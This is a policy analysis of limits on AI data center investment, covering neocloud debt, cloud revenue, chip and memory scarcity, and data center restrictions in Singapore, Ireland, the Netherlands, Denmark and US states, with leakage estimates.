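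Expensive debt has so far changed who pays for CoreWeave's data centers more than how many it builds. In November the company raised the bottom of its 2026 capital spending forecast from $35 billion to $37 billion and left the top at $39 billion. Its finance chief ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields, according to Gulf News. CoreWeave expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, and wants such payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. Debt costs could have more effect on how much it builds that year, when analysts expect its capital spending to reach about $50 billion, according to The Daily Upside. In the third quarter CoreWeave paid $846 million in interest, four times its operating income.

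A crisis among neoclouds would not by itself stop the growth of AI investment. UBS attributes about 8% of AI capex to them, according to Asianet Newsable, so if they halved their spending, the total would fall by about 4%. The fall would be smaller if hyperscalers bought the chips instead of renting them, and larger if lenders became wary of other AI companies.

### Revenue as a limit

Customers were buying more AI compute than ever in late 2026. Third-quarter cloud revenue was up 103% from a year earlier at Google, 62% at Oracle and 48% at Azure, and all three were growing faster than in the previous quarter. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39%. CoreWeave reports that rents for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% within a quarter. Those rents would probably have been among the first prices to fall if supply had overtaken demand.

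The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, argues that disappointing returns could sharply reduce investment. This could happen even if revenue grows quickly, because revenue must eventually cover the costs. According to The Daily Upside, Gartner expects data center operators' costs to total $8.5 trillion through 2030, but expects consumers and businesses to spend only $3.6 trillion on AI in that period. Some of today's cloud revenue also comes from AI developers who pay with investors' money. If investors lost confidence in a developer such as OpenAI, it would have to rent less compute, and its cloud providers would have less reason to build data centers.

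It is hard to tell when weak demand has begun to limit investment. Leaked figures from Anthropic show that its revenue growth slowed from 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but at 45% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Companies also spread the cost of servers and buildings over several years in their accounts, so the expense will keep reducing profits after the money is spent. Meta's depreciation charge for servers and network equipment rose by 54% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Globes, and the company has another $89.5 billion of assets under construction, most of which it has not started to depreciate. Profits could therefore disappoint investors even while sales grow.

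So far, investors' displeasure has not reduced spending plans. Alphabet kept its 2026 spending forecast in October and promised a large increase for 2027, and Meta raised the bottom of its range, although both companies' shares fell after their results. If revenue did collapse, companies could cancel chip orders faster than leases and long-term supply contracts, so investment would probably fall over several quarters.

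### Does scarcity make policy useless or easier?

These shortages suggest that restricting investment will not reduce chip sales unless it removes more than the excess demand. Suppose packaging plants can complete 10 million AI chips a year and buyers want 14 million. A moratorium on new data centers that cuts demand by 3 million would leave sales at 10 million, because other buyers would take the chips. If it cut demand by 5 million, sales would fall to 9 million. CNews puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply. If that is right, a policy aimed at buyers would have to cut demand by more than half to reduce sales. The real threshold is probably lower, since customers who fear a shortage tend to order more than they need.

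This argument holds only if the other buyers have somewhere to put the chips and the money to pay for them. It is also about the quantity of compute, not spending. With fewer bidders, memory makers might have to accept a margin below 80%, and companies would then spend less on the same number of chips. A moratorium could therefore slow the growth of investment in dollars without slowing the growth of compute.

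The conclusion also becomes weaker over time. A law passed in 2027 would mainly affect data centers due to open in 2028 or later, when most of the new chip factories should be running. A restriction that changes nothing at first can also reduce the supply of chips several years later, because TSMC looks at the progress of American data centers before it expands. If a moratorium convinced TSMC that its customers would lack data centers, it might build fewer factories.

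Scarcity may instead make policy easier, because so much of the world's compute depends on a few suppliers. A government that limited TSMC's packaging or the Korean companies' output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would affect every buyer at once, and during a shortage each chip not made would reduce the world's compute. The government would need legal authority or strong influence over companies in Taiwan or South Korea, and the limit would have to apply to total production. If it only excluded certain buyers, others would take their share.

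This kind of control lasts only until other suppliers can expand. Intel already offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging, and a strict limit on TSMC would send more customers to Intel. Manufacturers would also have reason to resist, because at current margins they would lose a large profit on every unit they did not sell.

The two conclusions can both be true because they concern different policies. While packaging is the binding constraint, a limit on packaging would slow investment immediately, and a moratorium on data centers might have no effect. If electricity became the binding constraint instead, a moratorium in places with spare power would reduce investment, and a limit on packaging would have no effect unless it was set below the amount buyers could use.

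Where financing limits investment, even the prospect of a policy may matter. Reuters reported in November that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections had raised concerns about tougher AI regulation and slower data center construction. Microsoft can borrow cheaply enough to ignore such concerns for now, but a neocloud whose bonds yield 16% may have to postpone a project because lenders fear a restriction, even if no legislature ever passes it.

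## Earlier data center restrictions in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands began restricting data centers between 2019 and 2022, so some results are now visible. All three held back new projects within their borders, though none stopped construction completely. The best figures on where the investment went instead are for Singapore. Based on these, Johor, the Malaysian state across the border, may have replaced anywhere from a small part to all of the investment Singapore turned away. Any effect on companies' worldwide spending was too small to detect.

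### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped new data centers through its control of land, without passing a law. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily release no more State land for data centers and allow no new ones on State land already in use. The *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, reports that in five years the government had approved 14 data centers with 768 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity (power for the computers themselves), up from 307 MW in the previous five. The ministry mentioned no size threshold. State agencies confirmed the pause only at the end of 2020, in a short statement to a newspaper, according to DatacenterDynamics' *After the moratorium*.

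Capacity probably kept growing during the pause, because companies could still build facilities the government had already authorized, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. The ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) puts Singapore's capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, and the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* puts it at 1,400 MW by May 2024. But BeBeez reports only 1,072 MW of live capacity for a later date, so part of the apparent growth may come from different counting methods.

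The government lifted the pause in January 2022 because it wanted data centers for the digital economy. To limit their use of land, water and energy, it began to ration new capacity through competitions (IMDA, *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022)). The first competition awarded about 80 MW to four of more than 20 applicants (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023)). The second provisionally awarded 200 MW in August 2026 to four companies that promised to run at least half of their capacity on green energy (Singapore Economic Development Board, *Four data centre proposals selected* (2026)). The two competitions together allocated about 60 MW a year after the pause ended, compared with about 150 MW a year in the five years to early 2021. Construction adds further delay. DayOne scheduled the first phase of a 20 MW data center from the 2023 awards for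 2026 (News Hub Asia, *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore*).

Meanwhile, Johor went from almost no capacity in 2020 to 397 MW in 2024, about 80% of Malaysia's total, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors the region's economies. A larger figure of 1,500 MW, from the market researcher DC Byte (2024), includes data centers that companies were still building or had only planned.

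The table gives rough estimates of leakage, the share of restricted investment that reappears elsewhere, based on how much of Johor's capacity companies would otherwise have built in Singapore. The estimates assume that without the pause Singapore would have approved about 150 MW a year, or 600 MW in the four years between the start of the pause and the first awards. Johor's capacity in 2024 was two-thirds of that. NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* reports that Malaysia had about 1,025 MW by the end of 2025, so Johor had about 800 MW if its share was still 80%.

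| Share of Johor's capacity diverted from Singapore | Leakage by 2024 | Leakage by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 13% |
| 25% | 17% | 33% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% |
| 75% | 50% | 100% |

Nobody knows which row is right, because companies would have built some of these data centers in Johor anyway. The 600 MW figure is probably too low, since the five years used to calculate the approval rate include part of the pause. A higher figure would reduce every percentage in the table.

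The diverted share is unlikely to be close to 100%. Johor's planned pipeline reached 8,542 MW in 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026). That is 14 times what Singapore turned away, so most of the pipeline must have other causes. AMRO lists the pause as one of several causes, alongside cheap electricity, plentiful water, low earthquake risk and Malaysia's neutrality between the United States and China. Malaysia also gives tax allowances for capital spending.

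However, these national advantages don't explain why so much of the capacity is in Johor. The area around Kuala Lumpur shares most of them and has had data centers since the 1990s, yet it had only 107 MW in 2024. Johor clearly benefited from being close to Singapore's undersea cables and skilled workers. It is still unclear how much the pause contributed, because companies might have crossed the border for cheaper land and power even if Singapore had kept approving projects.

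Capacity figures also overstate how much computing moved. Malaysian data centers used 603 MW in June 2025, less than half of the 1,276 MW they had declared as their maximum demand, according to EdgeProp. New data centers often fill up over several years, so the gap may close.

### Ireland's freeze on grid connections

Ireland restricted data centers through the electricity grid. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, directed grid operators to offer data centers connections only if doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The regulator considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But its criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. Developers faced an effective freeze in and around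 Dublin, where most of Ireland's data centers are.

Ireland's regulator was worried about the security of the electricity supply and the country's climate targets. Demand had grown by 24% since 2015, and data centers were a key reason to expect further growth, according to Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres*.

On December 12, 2025, the regulator replaced the freeze with conditions. A new data center must have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its demand, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists further criteria for connections above 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts), including new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data center's annual demand. The policy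 covers all new applications by data centers but no other industry, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025).

O'Neill and Loughrey's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* describes this as a new deal in which data centers may grow if they bring their own power. The deal could increase investment per data center. Lee and Greenbaum assume that new power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt. At that price, generation for a 100 MW data center would cost about $250 million, or about 8% of the roughly $3 billion it costs to build and equip the data center at Epoch AI's prices. Delay may be a larger obstacle than cost, because gas turbines are scarce.

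Leakage from the Irish freeze can't be estimated the way it was for Singapore. The freeze applied to new connection offers, so data centers with older agreements could keep expanding within them, and capacity could rise while the freeze blocked new projects. No single neighbor obviously took Ireland's place, either. A company without a connection in Dublin could serve many of its customers from Frankfurt, London or Madrid, where data centers were growing anyway. Measuring leakage would require a list of the projects that Ireland stopped and where their owners built instead.

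### Amsterdam's two bans

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer halted all new data centers without warning. They used a preparatory decision, a Dutch planning instrument that blocks development while a municipality writes new rules. Developers had been buying up land, and data centers had contributed to several power failures in 2018, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Amsterdam's data centre industry resumes activity*.

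A year later the municipalities lifted the ban and set limits on power use until 2030. The size of Haarlemmermeer's limit is unclear, because the law firm Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* gives 550 MVA and Data Centre Magazine gives 750 MVA.

Amsterdam introduced another temporary stop on new data centers at the end of 2023 and extended it in April 2025, saying it needed the land and grid capacity for housing and other urban development. The city will not reconsider until 2030. Projects can still go ahead if their developers applied before December 28, 2023 or had reached a late stage of negotiations, and four applications met that deadline (NL Times, 2025).

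Five years after its first ban, Amsterdam was still Europe's third-largest data center market, though Paris was about to overtake it, according to DatacenterDynamics' *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium*. This is weak evidence that projects moved to France, because Paris could have grown faster for its own reasons. Some investment was meant to move only a short distance, as Amsterdam planned its next cluster of data centers in Almere, 30 kilometers away, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*. Estimating leakage would require figures for the projects that Amsterdam lost, not just its rank among European markets.

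### The Dutch limit on hyperscale sites

In February 2022, the Dutch national government imposed a nine-month halt on very large data centers, followed by a lasting rule that forbids municipalities to zone land for new hyperscale data centers. NL Times describes these as data centers with a grid connection of at least 70 MW and an area of at least 10 hectares. The rule exempts one area in the province of Groningen and another in North Holland, according to the law firm CMS's *Netherlands prohibits creating hyperscale data centres until national guidelines are passed*. It also exempts sites that already existed or had permission when it took effect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*.

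The best-known cancellation of that period was Meta's planned data center in Zeewolde. Meta gave up the project after local protests, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft gains construction permission for data center in Hollands Kroon*. The halt did not cause the cancellation, because the government had expressly left Zeewolde out of it.

Microsoft received its permit in Hollands Kroon, the municipality with the exempt sites in North Holland. In July 2026 it bought another 37.5 hectares there but had no concrete construction plans, according to IO+'s *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center* (2026). Blackridge Research's *Seven New Hyperscale Data Centers Under Construction in the Netherlands* lists seven large projects elsewhere, with connections of up to 70 MW and sites of up to 10 hectares. Blackridge sells data on construction projects, and its count may be imprecise.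 If it is roughly right, developers have responded to the size limit by building up to it.

A project in Amsterdam's port shows how a developer could exceed the power threshold without the project being classed as hyperscale. The British company Pure DC is building three 85-meter towers there, with Microsoft as the only tenant, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. Each tower has its own permit and a reported demand of 26 MW. The combined 78 MW is above the threshold, but Dutch News' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026) reports that the province of North Holland treats the towers as three separate data centers, none of them hyperscale.

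Splitting the project may not have been necessary. The go-ahead made news in January 2026, but Pure DC had received its permit and a power guarantee two to three years before the 2022 rule, according to Techzine's *Data center for Microsoft consumes up to 420M liters of industrial water*. The rule would probably also have exempted a single building with a permit that old. The towers are also tall enough to fit within 10 hectares, according to W.Media's *Microsoft’s upcoming data center in Amsterdam raises power and land use concerns*, so they might not have met both of the rule's criteria even as one data center.

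The reported power figures are also inconsistent. The permit application gives a yearly consumption of 807 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 92 MW, more than a 78 MW connection could deliver.

The province's reading still leaves a large gap in the rule. A developer could build three 69 MW data centers side by side and rent them all to one company, for a total of 207 MW, without the site counting as hyperscale. The government could close this gap by adding up the capacity of neighboring buildings that share an owner or tenant.

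### Denmark's grid priority law

Denmark adopted a different kind of restriction on October 1, 2026. Grid operators there used to connect projects largely in the order they applied. Under the new law, which took effect on October 12, they must put data centers with large, constant demand last, behind households and essential services, electrification projects, and batteries (Mondaq, *Nye regler for elnettet vedtaget* (2026)). A data center can move into the first group, with households and essential services, if an essential service depends on it. Others can still connect if they don't displace users with higher priority, but operators may reserve capacity for users who have not yet applied. Projects keep any capacity already allocated to them.

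Datacenter Forum reports that applicants in Denmark had asked for about 60 gigawatts of new grid connections, compared with the country's peak demand of about 7 gigawatts, and that the state-owned grid operator had paused new connections for three months. According to Eurofound, the industry association Dansk Industri accepts temporary priorities but objects to systematically putting data centers last.

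It is too early to measure the law's effect on construction. A shorter queue would not show that investment had fallen, because the 60 gigawatts in the queue also include batteries and fuel plants, and developers often apply for more connections than they will use. Some developers could turn to Britain, which gives data centers priority for grid connections, according to Dagens PS's *Ny nödlag*.

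### From small markets to a large country

These governments wanted to protect their land, grids and climate targets, so a data center moving abroad was consistent with their goals, but it would be a failure for a policy meant to slow AI investment as a whole.

Singapore's pause could hardly have affected worldwide spending, even if none of the blocked capacity had moved elsewhere. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, the missing 600 MW would have cost about $26 billion, or $6.6 billion a year over four years. That is less than 5% of the roughly $150 billion the four hyperscalers spent in 2023. The real loss was smaller, because Johor replaced some of the capacity and ordinary cloud servers cost less than AI chips. Analysts have misjudged yearly spending by a quarter or more, so they could not have found an effect this small in company accounts.

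A restriction in a large country could have more effect than Singapore's did. Companies leaving Singapore needed only a few hundred megawatts elsewhere. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts to come online in the United States in 2027, almost 100 times what Johor had running in 2024. Peninsular Malaysia's power system has a capacity of only 27 gigawatts. If the United States stopped building data centers, other countries could not replace most of that capacity within a year or two, so leakage would be low at first and rise as they added power plants. A restriction in a single US state would have an effect closer to that of Singapore's, because developers could move to a neighboring state.

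Places that receive displaced projects may also start to restrict them. The Malaysian state of Johor has banned two types of data center that use extremely large amounts of water, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Malaysia has also raised electricity costs for data centers by an estimated 5–15% and penalizes operators that reserve much more power than they use, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. But these limits may do little to slow AI. According to CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’*, the federal government has been turning away non-AI data centers for about two years, which leaves more power for AI data centers.

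Most of this evidence also comes from before the AI boom, when data centers mainly served nearby customers who needed fast responses, so companies had a reason to stay close to Singapore or Amsterdam. Companies can train AI models much farther away, so a restriction today could send investment to more distant countries. But a displaced data center is now more likely to take scarce chips or power equipment from another project, which makes leakage look larger than it is.

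## State and local pauses on data centers in the United States

State and local pauses have so far delayed few American data centers, but they could delay many more after the elections of November 2026. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, according to Cleanview (2026), a research company that tracks data center projects. These states hold 41% of the country's data center capacity that developers have announced but not begun to build. If all nine stopped every new project for a year and no projects moved elsewhere, developers would start building about 15.6 gigawatts (GW) less than the 38 GW they now start each year. The real reduction would probably be much smaller, because many projects already have approvals and others can move to states without a pause.

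### What each authority can stop

A data center usually needs approvals from a local government, state agencies, and a utility or grid operator. Any of them can delay a project, but each has gaps in its authority.

| Authority | Can stop | Usually cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Governor | State environmental permits and the use of state land | Local approvals, or projects that already have their state permits |
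| Legislature | Any new project in the state, by passing a law | Anything, if the governor vetoes the law and too few members vote to override |
| Utility regulator or grid operator | New grid connections | Data centers that generate all their own power |
| Town or county | Zoning changes, site plans and sometimes water service | The same project in the next county |

Governors act through the agencies they oversee. In Oregon, Tina Kotek effectively imposed a moratorium by asking the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. Utility regulators are often more independent of governors. Georgia's voters elect the commission that sets the terms on which Georgia Power serves data centers, and in November they gave Democrats a majority on it.

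A developer can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building a gas plant on the site. But the plant needs an air permit, often from an office under the governor (Thomas, 2026, *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*). A state can also block the plant's fuel supply, as New Mexico did with a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW power plant at a campus for OpenAI and Oracle. In a separate analysis, Cleanview (2026) concluded from satellite images that the campus will probably open late.

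None of these authorities can stop a company from buying chips.

### New York's order and Maine's veto

New York became the first state with a statewide pause on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order suspends certain state environmental permits for new or expanded data centers of 50 MW or more, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Applications that the state's environmental department had already declared complete can go ahead. Hochul exempted facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and local governments can still issue their own permits.

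Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) points out that the order sets no fixed end date. The state's Department of Public Service must complete an environmental impact statement within 12 months, and the pause runs until the department submits the statement and its findings, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. If the department misses that deadline, the pause will last longer than a year.

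New York's order probably stops little construction in the near term, because developers have built hardly any large data centers in the state (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). But in May 2026, developers' requests to connect nearly 12 GW of data centers were waiting in the state's grid queue, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025 (Linklaters, 2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) gives a similar total but notes that it includes other large electricity users.

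*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (Bisnow, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of what the order affects. At Epoch AI's prices, $10 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt of data center capacity with chips, or about one gigawatt of buildings and power equipment without them. Most of the requests in the queue were therefore probably too speculative to count as halted development.

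New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill on June 4. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the bill would suspend state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, and would add labor, energy and public hearing requirements, some of which start at 1 MW. It would exempt projects already under construction. Hochul had earlier called land use a matter for local governments, according to Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. She issued her own order instead. By November 23 she had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

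Maine came close to becoming the first state to pause data centers. Its legislature voted on April 14 to pause those larger than 20 MW until 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and on electricity customers. Governor Janet Mills supported the bill's aim but vetoed it ten days later because it made no exception for a data center planned in the town of Jay, on the site of a paper mill that closed in 2023, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

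### The two Texas pauses

Texas matters far more because developers plan to build more there than in any other state. Republican Governor Greg Abbott, who had promoted the state as a center of AI development, introduced two overlapping pauses in 2026, only one of which has ended.

ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, stopped approving new connections for large data centers in August. In September the state's environmental regulator also stopped issuing permits to data centers. The regulator resumed issuing them on November 17, two weeks after Governor Greg Abbott lost his bid for re-election, but ERCOT's pause continued. Rystad Energy expects the next decisions in December. ERCOT has to finish an audit by December 10, and the state utility regulator meets on December 17.

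About half of the capacity planned in Texas would come from data centers that generate some or all of their own power. The environmental regulator's pause also applied to them, because it covered air permits for gas plants as well as the stormwater permits that every construction site needs.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data-center permits from January 19, 2027, until the legislature passes protections for residents. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* (2026) reports that she does not think she can stop projects the state has already approved. A bill supported by most state senators would set rules on cooling, water reporting and the grid from September 1, 2027. If Hinojosa waits for those rules to take effect, her moratorium would last a little over seven months.

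The gap between the two permit pauses gives developers time to prepare, and Rystad Energy thinks some will apply for stormwater permits early so that they can clear land before January. It estimates that about 1 GW of capacity would be delayed nationwide without a new Texas pause. A new Texas pause until September would raise that to about 3 GW, or to as little as 1.5 GW if many developers apply early. The 3 GW estimate assumes that agencies resume approvals about two months after the pause ends. If they need six to eight months to work through the backlog, about 7 GW would be delayed, so how quickly agencies resume approvals could matter more than how long the pause lasts.

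### Local moratoria and the November ballot

Most restrictions are local. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data centers, usually while officials wrote development standards. Dorsey and Wagoner (2026), in *Slowing Data Center Construction Signals the Need for Pro-Growth Reforms*, an article for the conservative Heritage Foundation, counted at least 54 local moratoria in July. Linklaters counted over 100, and Tom's Hardware counted more than 300 local bans. The totals may differ because new moratoria were appearing all year and because some counts may include expired or proposed ones.

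The data firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 local referendums on data centers in 12 states in November, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters approved further restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete, according to *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (Associated Press, 2026). *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Economics counted 46 local measures that had passed or were about to, at least 17 of them outright bans on large data centers.

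These votes are better evidence that data centers are unpopular than that the votes affect investment. Referendums tend to take place where people already oppose data centers, and a developer may have only one project there or none. Rystad Energy estimates that Ohio's local bans could block about 1 GW, though it is not yet clear whether the bans apply to projects that already have approval.

### What the election changed

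The nine states that Cleanview counts hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, or 41% of the national pipeline. Texas has 88.4 GW, Ohio 21.9 GW, Georgia 20.2 GW and the other six about 28 GW combined. Without Texas, the share falls to about 18%. A separate 18% of planned capacity is in states whose winning candidates support other changes, such as to tax breaks, but have not called for a pause.

Promises also differ in strength. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia wants a pause on all new data center construction. Amy Acton in Ohio supports a conditional moratorium that would exempt data centers that meet standards such as using union labor and supplying their own energy. She has not said whether she would impose it by executive order, and Republicans still control both chambers of Ohio's legislature.

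Other analysts reached different totals because they used different criteria. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, found that 12 of the 34 winning governors in races already called supported bans or moratoria, according to the Associated Press. Stock and Thornton named seven states where a winner had met the stricter test of promising to start or extend a pause, plus Alaska and Kansas, where supporters of a moratorium were leading. Wisconsin is not on their list, although its governor-elect, David Crowley, came to support a moratorium during the campaign.

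Rystad Energy's figure of 77% is the share of announced capacity in states that will have Democratic governors. It is easy to misread as the share facing a pause, but most of those governors campaigned on making data centers pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. Rystad Energy also uses a smaller pipeline, with 300 GW planned for 2027–2030, while Cleanview's numbers imply about 387 GW.

The election may have contributed to a fall in stocks two days later, when the S&P 500 lost more than 4% and the Nasdaq 100 lost 6.4%. Stock and Thornton attributed the fall to expectations of tighter regulation, while the Associated Press linked it to fears that costlier borrowing would slow data center construction.

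Most of the new governors take office in January, so the first month brought more plans than decisions. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised an order on her first day, and the state's legislators are considering a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). In Illinois, negotiations over a bill to regulate data centers without pausing them broke down again, and its supporters hope to agree on new wording by December 18, CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) reports. The clearest change to take effect eased restrictions, as Texas resumed issuing permits.

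### Construction slowed before the election

Pauses should affect construction starts well before they affect how much compute companies have. Cleanview's analysts check new satellite images of data center sites every month and record a start when a building's foundation and steel begin to go up, rather than when the land is cleared.

By this measure, developers started 11.7 GW in the second quarter of 2026, the most on record, and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28%. The number of buildings fell from 96 to 65, while their average size rose slightly. The third quarter was still the third-highest on record and 55% above the same quarter of 2025.

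In October developers started building another 4.6 GW of data centers, nearly twice as much as in October 2025. At that pace the fourth quarter would set a record of about 14 GW. But three large buildings, in West Virginia, Michigan and Texas, made up 35% of October's total. If they had started a month earlier, the third-quarter drop would have been 14% instead of 28%. When buildings are this large, moving a few start dates by a few weeks can look like a change in the national trend.

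The capacity already being built is larger than any of these changes. Developers had 58 GW under construction in November, compared with 65 GW in operation. They had started 38 GW over the previous twelve months, twice as much as in the twelve months before that.

The Texas pauses probably explain little of the third-quarter dip. ERCOT's pause began in August and the environmental regulator's in September, so neither covered the whole quarter. If Texas's share of starts matched its share of the planned pipeline, about 23%, the state would have accounted for 2.7 GW of the second quarter's total. Stopping every start in Texas for two of the three months would then have removed about 1.8 GW, a little over half of the 3.3 GW decline.

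The pauses did not stop every start, either. Developers started a 450 MW building in Abilene in October, while both pauses were in force. A building whose steel is going up usually got its permits months earlier, and Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* presumed that the new moratorium would have little effect on construction already under way in Texas. Figures for starts by state and month would settle the question, but they have not been published. Without them, an ordinary lull after a record quarter is at least as good an explanation, and shortages of power equipment could also have contributed.

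Other measures of construction conflict. MSCI's *US Big Picture* (2026) reports that construction starts more than doubled in 2025 to over 12 GW, excluding data centers that companies build for themselves. Gittelsohn's *U.S. Data Center Construction Fell Amid Permit and Power Delays* (2026) reports the first fall in construction since 2020. Both could be right if they cover different markets, or if one counts starts and the other counts all capacity under construction.

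### How many projects have pauses blocked?

The research firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of data centers to open in the United States in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Work on the other 7 GW had not started. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) notes that this capacity could still open, but only if construction sped up dramatically. Sightline's figures are the source of a widely repeated claim that developers canceled or delayed half of the data centers planned for 2026. Dorsey and Wagoner repeat the claim and blame local moratoria, tax changes and slow grid connections, but the figures don't show that developers canceled any of the projects.

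The count of 5 GW was also probably much too low. SemiAnalysis found more than that under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone.

Tom's Hardware reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed just three US projects. That low count is consistent with most bans covering places where nobody was about to build, but it could leave out projects that developers never proposed because they expected a refusal. Opposition can also end a project without a moratorium. In July 2026, the developer QTS abandoned a 2,100-acre data center project near the Manassas battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026).

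Growth in the number of planned projects is also weak evidence that pauses have failed. Construction Dive (2026) reported that planned projects in Cleanview's database rose by 203% between March and August, despite the spread of moratoria. But the number of operating data centers in the same database rose by 124%, and the country cannot have more than doubled its data centers in five months. Cleanview must have been adding existing projects to its database, so better coverage also explains an unknown part of the growth in planned projects.

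### What a one-year pause would remove

A simple formula gives the amount of construction that pauses would prevent:

starts removed = *S* × *p* × *e* × (1 − *L*)

*S* is the capacity that developers would otherwise start in a year, *p* is the share of that capacity in states with a pause, *e* is the share of projects in those states that the pause can stop, and *L* (leakage) is the share of the stopped projects that companies replace in other states. The results below assume 38 GW of starts, 41% of them in the nine states, and a pause that stops every project there.

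| Leakage | Starts removed | Share of national starts | If Texas does not pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 GW | 41% | 6.9 GW |
| 50% | 7.8 GW | 21% | 3.4 GW |
| 80% | 3.1 GW | 8% | 1.4 GW |

The most important assumption, which may be wrong, is that construction starts are spread across states in the same way as planned capacity. Developers have announced about ten times as much capacity as they start in a year, and much of it will never be built. If Texas has more than its share of speculative announcements, the nine states have less than 41% of actual starts. If their share is 25%, a pause would remove 9.5 GW, assuming no leakage. States where developers have already secured power could equally have a larger share of starts than of announcements.

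The table also assumes that all nine governors keep their promises at the same time and for a full year, and that starts would otherwise have stayed at 38 GW. Starts doubled over the past year, and if they doubled again, every figure in the table except the percentages would double too.

The least realistic assumption is that a pause stops every project. Rystad Energy estimates that only 16% of next year's starts nationwide still need approval. If the same share applied in the nine states, pauses would remove 2.5 GW even if no projects moved to other states. The share is probably higher in Texas, where Rystad Energy thinks a new permit pause would affect most of the projects it expects. Its own estimate of about 3 GW delayed nationwide is similar to the bottom row of the table. The table's figure is low because projects move to other states, while Rystad Energy's is low because most projects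 already have the approvals they need.

Nobody has measured leakage between US states during the AI boom. It could be high, because the other 41 states have about 228 GW of planned capacity, enough for six years of construction starts at the current rate. A company with a paused site in Ohio might bring forward one in Indiana, but only if the Indiana site has power, and the move may take that power from another project.

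Companies would have less new compute about two years after a pause began, though the lag varies. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios. Epoch AI found that the largest campuses took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Small projects can be faster. A developer that broke ground on a 60 MW data center in Texas in July 2026 plans to finish in less than eight months, according to CNA's *Giga Energy signs $1 billion lease for Texas AI data center* (2026). A pause that began in January 2027 would therefore mostly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029.

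Pauses would reduce construction spending first and chip spending later, if at all. At Epoch AI's figure of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the 15.6 GW in the top row would cost about $470 billion to build and equip. Only about $150 billion of that is for buildings and power equipment. The rest is for chips and other hardware that companies could install at other sites, or that other buyers would take while chips are scarce.

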